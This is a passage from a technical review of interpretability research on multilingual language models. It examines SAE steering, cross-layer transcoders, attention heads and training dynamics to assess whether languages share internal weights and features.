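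Deng and colleagues used SAE features to decide when to steer, adding a steering vector only at tokens where features of the language they wanted to replace were active. They gave models text in one language and tried to make them continue in another. They compared this method, applied in three consecutive layers, with an ordinary steering vector applied at every token in one layer.

The switched version succeeded more often in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, and had a lower loss on other languages in 25. In the French test on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the success rate rose from 86.8% to 96.1%, and the loss on other languages fell from 3.5 to 2.7. The two methods also differed in the number of layers, so the switch may not explain the whole improvement. But in a related test, constant steering became less effective when applied to more layers, which suggests that the switch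 does help.

An SAE version of the German edit could use the same idea and subtract a German feature only where it is active. This would answer much of the objection to such an edit, because text in which the feature is inactive would not change. The result would still depend on how accurately the feature detects German, and the SAE would have to run alongside the model. The edit would also not directly show which weights handle German.

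Deng and colleagues' method uses SAE features to determine when to steer, but takes the steering vector from the average difference between two languages' activations. This may be a good way to combine the two. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested ways of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, with 70 questions in each of 32 languages. It scored methods out of 100 for producing the right language and a relevant answer. Steering with average differences scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a version that calculated the differences between SAE features. For German, the scores were 95.4 and 51.2.

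That benchmark used one existing set of SAEs, so multilingual training might narrow the gap. Still, together with Qian and Scherrer's results, it suggests that SAE features may be more useful for detecting a language than for controlling it.

SAEs have a clear advantage in scale. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides SAEs for every layer of seven models, including one with 27 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the model in the German experiment. In one example, a Qwen3 model unexpectedly inserted Chinese into an English answer. The researchers found a highly active Chinese feature, and suppressing it stopped the mixing. This is a single case, but it involves a fluent model and a problem that users encounter.

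The most useful comparison would be on the 67-million-parameter model, where training an SAE on the input of the same value matrix would take little compute. Researchers could suppress German with the original multiplier, the SAE-based weight edit and the switched form of steering, and measure the loss on English, French, Spanish and Italian text after each. They should adjust the three methods until they damage German performance equally, since a weaker edit of any kind would have fewer side effects.

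## Computations traced in small models trained on chosen language mixtures

An SAE identifies the features present at one point in a model, but does not show how earlier layers produced them or how later layers use them. Circuit tracing partly shows this by following features from layer to layer. Harrasse and colleagues applied it to models they had trained themselves, which let them choose how much text each language contributed.

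### Nine models in five languages

The training languages were English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four models with 12 layers and 177.6 million parameters were trained on web text. Four smaller models, with 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters, were trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, translated to cover all five languages. In each group, English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. A ninth model, with 12 layers, was trained without English.

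The 12-layer models were trained on about 3.55 billion tokens and the 4-layer models on about 1.37 billion, which gives roughly these amounts for each language other than English.

| English share | Share of each other language | Tokens per other language, 12 layers | Tokens per other language, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 89 million | 34 million |
| 70% | 7.5% | 266 million | 103 million |
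| 50% | 12.5% | 444 million | 171 million |
| 20% | 20% | 710 million | 274 million |
| None | 25% | 888 million | No such model |

All the models use the same tokenizer, which the researchers built from equal amounts of text in each language so that differences between the models would come from the training mixture. Even the models trained on 90% English text predicted the other languages reasonably well.

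### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

For each model, Harrasse and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to imitate the MLPs. In each layer, the CLT reads the vector h that enters the MLP and calculates the strengths z of its features:

z = ReLU(W h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features are off at any one token. Each feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and every later layer, with a different write vector for each. For example, the imitation of layer 5's MLP output is the sum of what the features in layers 0 to 5 write there. A CLT can keep a signal going across layers with one feature, while an ordinary transcoder would need a new one in every layer, so the CLT's graphs are simpler.

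Training penalises the squared difference between the imitation and the true MLP output, the number of active features, and features that never become active. The researchers sampled activations equally from the five languages, even for the models trained mainly on English, because otherwise English would have dominated the dictionary.

The CLT has 24,576 features in each layer. For a 12-layer model, its write vectors contain about 1.5 billion numbers, more than eight times as many as the model has parameters, so it is not a compact description of the model. Harrasse and colleagues stopped training the CLT when fewer than 10 features were active on average and it explained more than 70% of the variation in the MLP outputs. Up to 30% could therefore remain unexplained, and some of that might be specific to one language.

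To build an attribution graph for a prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced each later one. They passed the earlier feature's output through the intervening layers and took the dot product of the result with the later feature's read vector. For example, if the earlier feature outputs (2, 0), the intervening layers turn this into (1, 1), and the later feature's read vector is (3, −1), the influence is 1 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 2.

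This calculation holds the attention patterns, normalisation steps and MLPs fixed at their values for that prompt, so that the influences can be added together. As a result, the graph can show information moving from one word to another, but it doesn't explain why attention selected the first word.

They then kept the features that together accounted for 80% of the influence on the prediction, and the connections that accounted for 95% of the influence between features (an appendix gives 85%). Finally, they manually grouped features with similar descriptions into clusters such as "say a sport". Pruning like this may leave out parts that two languages share, as the naive graphs for "princess" and "prince" did.

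### Scoring how multilingual a feature is

Harrasse and colleagues gave every CLT feature a multilingual score. They counted the 16-token sequences in each language in which the feature was active at least once, and converted the counts into shares p that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum:

score = −(sum of p × log p) ÷ log 5

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and a feature equally common in all five scores 1. Even splits between two, three and four languages score about 0.43 (log 2 ÷ log 5), 0.68 and 0.86.

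The score measures how widely a feature's activity is spread across languages, so different patterns can have similar scores. A feature scores 0.48 if 80% of its sequences are German and 5% come from each of the other languages. A feature split evenly between German and French scores lower, at 0.43, although most people would call the first feature German and the second shared.

To compare layers, the researchers averaged the scores, giving more weight to features that were active more often. A few very common features can therefore dominate the average. For example, a layer might have five language features, each active on 80% of the tokens in its own language and so on 16% of all tokens. It might also have 80 fully shared features, each active on 1% of all tokens. The two groups have equal total weight, so the layer's average is 0.5, even though 94% of its features are fully shared.

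The researchers calculated each score once from a balanced sample of 600,000 sequences and once from the 100 sequences that activated the feature most strongly. A feature that is active in every language but strongest in German could score 1 by the first method and 0 by the second. Average scores from the top 100 sequences were lower, but both methods gave the same overall pattern across layers.

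### Shared middle layers, except in the 4-layer models

In all the 12-layer models, whatever the language mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again towards the end. In the model trained without English, the score peaked in layers 5 and 6, so shared middle layers do not require English as a hub. Harrasse and colleagues allow that English may still have a special role in models trained mostly on it.

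Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model trained by someone else, also had more multilingual features in its middle layers, but its score jumped in the last layer instead of falling. The researchers think this may be a side effect of how they trained the CLT, since some weakly active features in that layer have little effect on the reconstruction but a large effect on the score.

The attribution graphs were broadly consistent with the averages. For lists of weekdays or seasons, and for pairs of opposites, the middle layers contained clusters shared by several languages. When the next word was a preposition, as in "It was a piece" or *J'ai bu une tasse* ("I drank a cup"), the graphs consisted mostly of features specific to one language. So the amount of sharing depends on the kind of word as well as the layer. However, the graphs cover only a few kinds of prompt, which researchers chose partly because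 the answer is easy to recognise.

The 4-layer models had similar scores in every layer, with no rise in the middle. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that this rise appears only above a minimum model size. The model used for the German edit also has four layers and about the same number of parameters. If languages share middle layers only in deeper models, even an accurate decomposition of this model may not show how deeper models organise their languages.

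The comparison does not isolate depth, because the 4-layer models also had fewer parameters and were trained on less text and much simpler text than the 12-layer models. The 4-layer models' stories were translations, so a lack of equivalent content across the five languages is unlikely to explain the result. Training a 4-layer model on the web mixture, or a 12-layer model on the stories, would help separate the effects of depth and data.

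The languages could still share computations even with similar scores in every layer, because the sharing could be spread across all four layers instead of concentrated in the middle.

German probably made up about 0.05% of the training text for the model edited in the German experiment, compared with 2.5% for the most English-heavy models that Harrasse and colleagues trained. The absolute amounts are much closer, at roughly 25 million German tokens for the edited model and 34 million for the 4-layer model with 90% English. But the edited model was also trained on far more English and code, which may have left less of its capacity for German.

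### One shared feature can stand for two neurons

The read and write vectors of a shared CLT feature belong to the transcoder rather than to the model. The feature looks like a shared piece of the model's weights because it has a single read vector and writes in the same directions in every language.

If the two neurons from the earlier SAE example, one for German plurals and one for French plurals, both write the same vector, a transcoder could imitate them perfectly with one feature that reads only the "plural" number. The graph would then contain one shared feature, although deleting the German neuron would leave French plurals intact.

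A transcoder, like ASPD, could just as easily make the opposite error and represent a model's single shared plural neuron as two features, one for each language.

Each transcoder reproduces either model perfectly on these inputs, with one active feature per plural token. The reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty therefore don't favour the transcoder that matches the model. Ablating the model's own neurons would distinguish the two models, because a researcher could remove German plurals without affecting French in the two-neuron model but not in the other.

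So the high scores in the middle layers are good evidence that the MLPs there perform computations with similar effects across languages, but weaker evidence about how many separate sets of weights perform those computations.

### Late features that select a language

In the 12-layer models, most of the very frequently active features were each specific to one language, and those that controlled the output language were in the late layers. A few were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. They were mostly inactive at the start of a sequence, where French, English and German can be hard to tell apart. According to the graphs, information about the language reached them directly from early features and from the tokens.

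Harrasse and colleagues tested these features by setting those of one language to zero and adding those of another, with strengths taken from a translated prompt. This moved the answer in the new language much higher in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but making it the top answer usually required changing other features too, or trying a range of strengths. The late features therefore influence the output language but do not fully control it.

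This is consistent with the German subcomponent being in the last layer of its model. Both results suggest that some of the computation for producing a particular language happens near the output, even in a model with no distinct group of middle layers shared across languages.

The match is inexact, because CLT features approximate the outputs of MLPs, while the German subcomponent belongs to an attention value matrix. A CLT of that model could not have represented this subcomponent as a separate feature. In an attribution graph, its effect would be part of the connections that pass through attention. Rescaling the subcomponent would change the strength of those connections, but the graph would not show that it caused the change.

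Languages that dominated the training data had fewer of these very common features. Harrasse and colleagues infer that English is the model's default, so a weaker signal is enough to produce it. If so, English might be harder than German to suppress by editing one or a few language features.

The paper also reports that different languages share 77% to 89% of their language-specific features. This does not fit its definition of a language-specific feature, which requires at least half of the feature's sequences to come from that language. A feature could meet that requirement for two languages only if each supplied exactly half of the sequences, which should be rare. The figures probably measure something else, so they are not good evidence of sharing.

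### Why a language does badly

The models had shared features for Arabic, German and Chinese but still did worse in these languages than in English. Harrasse and colleagues used several methods to try to find out why.

One experiment used prompts such as 'The opposite of "men" is "'. The researchers found a cluster that promoted "women" and another that copied "men". In Arabic, the first cluster was missing from the graph for the model trained on 90% English but appeared in the graph for the model trained on 50%. Even in the balanced model, it was more active in English than in the other languages. When the researchers added the missing cluster's write vectors to the residual stream, the model gave the right answer in Arabic. Strengthening a "say a sport" cluster also corrected the model's answer to the Arabic version of "Football, cycling, baseball are all".

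These interventions are weaker evidence for the diagnosis than they might seem, because the researchers tried strengths from 1 to 30 for the cluster they wanted to strengthen and from −30 to −1 for the copying cluster, then chose the ones that worked best. A large enough push towards "women" should make almost any model output "women". A useful control would measure how strong a push is needed in English when the model fails for some other reason.

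Tokenization explains some of the difference between Arabic and English. Although the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language, it used an average of 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. About 89% of the Arabic fragments had no meaning on their own, compared with 58% in English. For example, the tokenizer split *al-radar* ("the radar") into *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*. The model used the layers up to layer 3 to reassemble such words, and the more a language was fragmented, the more weakly its tokens were connected to the clusters needed for the answer (a correlation of −0.82).

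The researchers also fine-tuned the base model separately on Arabic, Chinese and German. They continued training the CLT on each new model's activations to see which features changed most. Features changed most in the late layers, where the changed features increased the probability of words in the target language. Fine-tuning also seemed to help the early layers assemble words in Arabic and German, but not in Chinese. Training on German changed some Arabic features too.

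A late feature can change because an earlier weight has altered its input, so changes in late features don't show that a weak language mainly needs changes to the late weights. Training the CLT further might also change some of its features even if the model stayed the same. The researchers have released both the original and the fine-tuned models, so anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other to see where they differ. Decomposing that difference would be a natural use of parameter decomposition, and perhaps easier than decomposing the whole model.

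### The same attention heads in English and Chinese

CLT graphs hold attention fixed, so they are poorly suited to tasks that depend mainly on which earlier tokens the model attends to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, studied such a task in English and Chinese by examining attention heads directly. If a text says that Susan and Mary visited a bar and Susan then handed a drink to someone, the model has to supply "Mary", the name that has occurred only once.

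BLOOM-560M preferred the right name in 100% of the English examples and 95% of the Chinese ones. The researchers recorded how often each attention head contributed substantially across 50 sentences in each language. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, and 0.48 between this task and a past-tense task when both were in English. Changing the task therefore altered the pattern of heads more than changing the language did.

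They also replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from altered sentences to find out what the heads did. Some heads detected the repeated name, others steered attention away from it, and a third group copied the remaining name. Most of these heads had the same role in both languages.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, an English model, and on a Chinese model with the same architecture. The two models used largely the same algorithm, although some of their heads differed. They were trained separately, so they shared no trained weights. Finding the same algorithm in German and French would therefore not show that the same weights perform it. BLOOM provides better evidence for shared weights because the same heads are involved, but a head is much larger than a rank-one subcomponent.

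In the past-tense task, English requires the verb to change to "walked" after "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", while the verb in the Chinese version stays the same. In Qwen2-0.5B, three heads that copied the verb were important in both languages. Two other heads that favoured past-tense words were frequently active only in English.

After the MLPs in the last four layers were removed, the correct verb was the model's top prediction in 18% of English examples, down from 58%. In Chinese, the share fell from about 26% to 24%, a difference of one verb out of 62. So the model seems to use these MLPs to change the form of the verb in English, but can predict Chinese verbs about as well without them.

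But this may be a difference between changing a verb and repeating it, not between the languages. An English verb like "put", which has the same form in the present and the past, would be a simple control, but the study included only regular verbs. If removing the late MLPs didn't impair "put", they would be needed for changing the verb, but if it impaired "put" as much as "walked", English verbs in general might depend on them.

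### Copying comes before translation

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, examined how a model acquires a cross-language ability. They trained a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, including German and French. Half the text was English, and each other language made up 6.25%. They saved the model every 185 million tokens, 200 times in total, and tested each version on translating single words for all 72 ordered language pairs.

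After about 9.5 billion training tokens, the model could repeat a word correctly 94% of the time, but when asked to translate, it often copied the word or one of the examples in the prompt. These copies peaked at about 56% of its answers. The first correct translations that shared no tokens with the original word appeared after about 11 billion tokens. By the end, the model translated 32% of words correctly.

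The model sometimes made mistakes by copying only part of a word. Asked to translate the German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken") into French, it copied the first token, *irr*, and produced *irréparable* instead of *erroné*. Shared tokens can therefore make two languages interact without any shared representation of meaning.

Körner and colleagues also changed the weights of the attention value matrices in layers 0 to 2, which they identified as the main contributors to copying. Doubling these matrices almost tripled copying in the final model. Halving them reduced copying and lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, mainly for words where copying gave the right answer. They describe this loss as minor, but a 4-point drop would remove an eighth of the model's accuracy.

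The intervention resembles the German edit, but it rescaled whole matrices rather than part of a value matrix. Its effect was harder to interpret in layers 6 to 9, where both strengthening and weakening the selected weights increased the copying of examples from the prompt. Copying therefore does not simply rise or fall with the strength of these weights, and a finer decomposition might reveal several functions within them.

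Körner and colleagues also tested when the middle layers became useful. They took an early version of the model and replaced every layer except 10 to 15 with those of the final model. When the middle layers came from about halfway through training, after 18.8 billion tokens, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. When they came from after 25 billion tokens, it reached 98%. Later improvements must therefore have come mostly from the other layers.

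This is good causal evidence about weights, which activation studies cannot provide. It shows when the middle layers were ready, but it does not show whether the languages share weights within them, because separate weights for German and French could have developed over the same period. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine the shared representations directly and that the model was still improving when training ended.

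### Do translated sentences encourage sharing?

Körner and colleagues suspect that translations that happen to appear in web text help a model learn to translate. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) tested the effect of adding translations deliberately. They trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each. About 80% of the text was English and 20% Finnish, and pairs of translated sentences made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the total.

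All four models had shared representations in their middle layers. Activations for a sentence and its translation had a correlation of about 0.7 in every model, using a measure that allows for each language rotating or stretching the activations differently. This was far higher than for mismatched sentences or in an untrained model. Close to 60% of neurons in layers 14 and 15 distinguished the two languages hardly better than chance, and the translated pairs again had no clear effect.

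Cosine similarity was less informative. Activations had higher cosine similarity for translated sentences than for unrelated ones even in an untrained model, perhaps because the translations share names and other tokens. A study that used only this measure could therefore report shared meaning in an untrained model.

Paired text seemed to reduce the number of neurons that responded mainly to one language, by up to 4% for Finnish and 8% for English at the loosest threshold. The difference disappeared at the strictest threshold. With only one model for each amount of paired text, such small differences could be due to chance. Paired text also seemed to help the languages align earlier in training.

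In all four models, the number of language-specific neurons fell at first, then rose as training continued. The models kept their shared middle layers even as this number rose, so it is a poor measure of how much two languages share. A count of German-specific subcomponents would have the same problem.

Leino and Tiedemann's results do not rule out the explanation favoured by Körner and colleagues. The ordinary web text Leino and Tiedemann used may already have contained so many translations that adding more would make little difference. To control for style and topic, they took 5% of every model's text from the translation collections, so even the model without pairs may have been trained on both halves of some pairs separately. A stronger test would remove all such text from the data.

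### "The opposite of small" in a larger model

Most of these models were very small, even for 2025. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, completes "The opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, and other features determined the language of the answer.

The researchers tested each part by replacing its features. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features made the model give a word similar to "small" in whichever language it was using, even though both sets of features came from English prompts. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Replacing the early features that detected the language changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

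These results are stronger evidence than an overlap in active features because the same intervention worked in several languages. But the synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal strength, so the traced features may have captured only part of the mechanism.

The experiment also showed that pruning can greatly reduce the number of features that count as shared across prompts. Of the 27 features in the shared clusters, 20 (74%) were active for all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appeared in all three pruned graphs.

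The shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word, while the French and Chinese words depended more on features specific to the output language. This is consistent with English being a default, but it does not mean that Claude translates every question into English first.

One question in three languages is a very small sample, so Anthropic also compared the features active in longer paragraphs and their translations. Overlap was again highest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English-Chinese and French-Chinese, pairs with different scripts. The pattern Harrasse and colleagues found in small models therefore extends to a much more capable one, and sharing seems to increase with scale.

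Text length also affects these measurements. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported that English and French translations of a paragraph share more active features in their last sentences than in their first, whereas unrelated sentences share fewer later in the paragraph. They take this as a sign that the model builds a richer representation of the meaning as it processes more text. Comparisons based on short prompts could therefore underestimate sharing, and the CLTs of Harrasse and colleagues, which processed only 16 tokens at a time, could miss features that need more context.

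In Claude's French graph, one important link between the features for "opposite" and "large" seemed to work by changing where attention heads attended. A graph that holds attention fixed cannot represent this step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for explaining attention patterns through pairs of features and adding them to attribution graphs. Applying this method to translated prompts could show whether the same pairs of features direct attention in German and French. Finding out whether they use the same parts of the query and key matrices would still require examining the weights.
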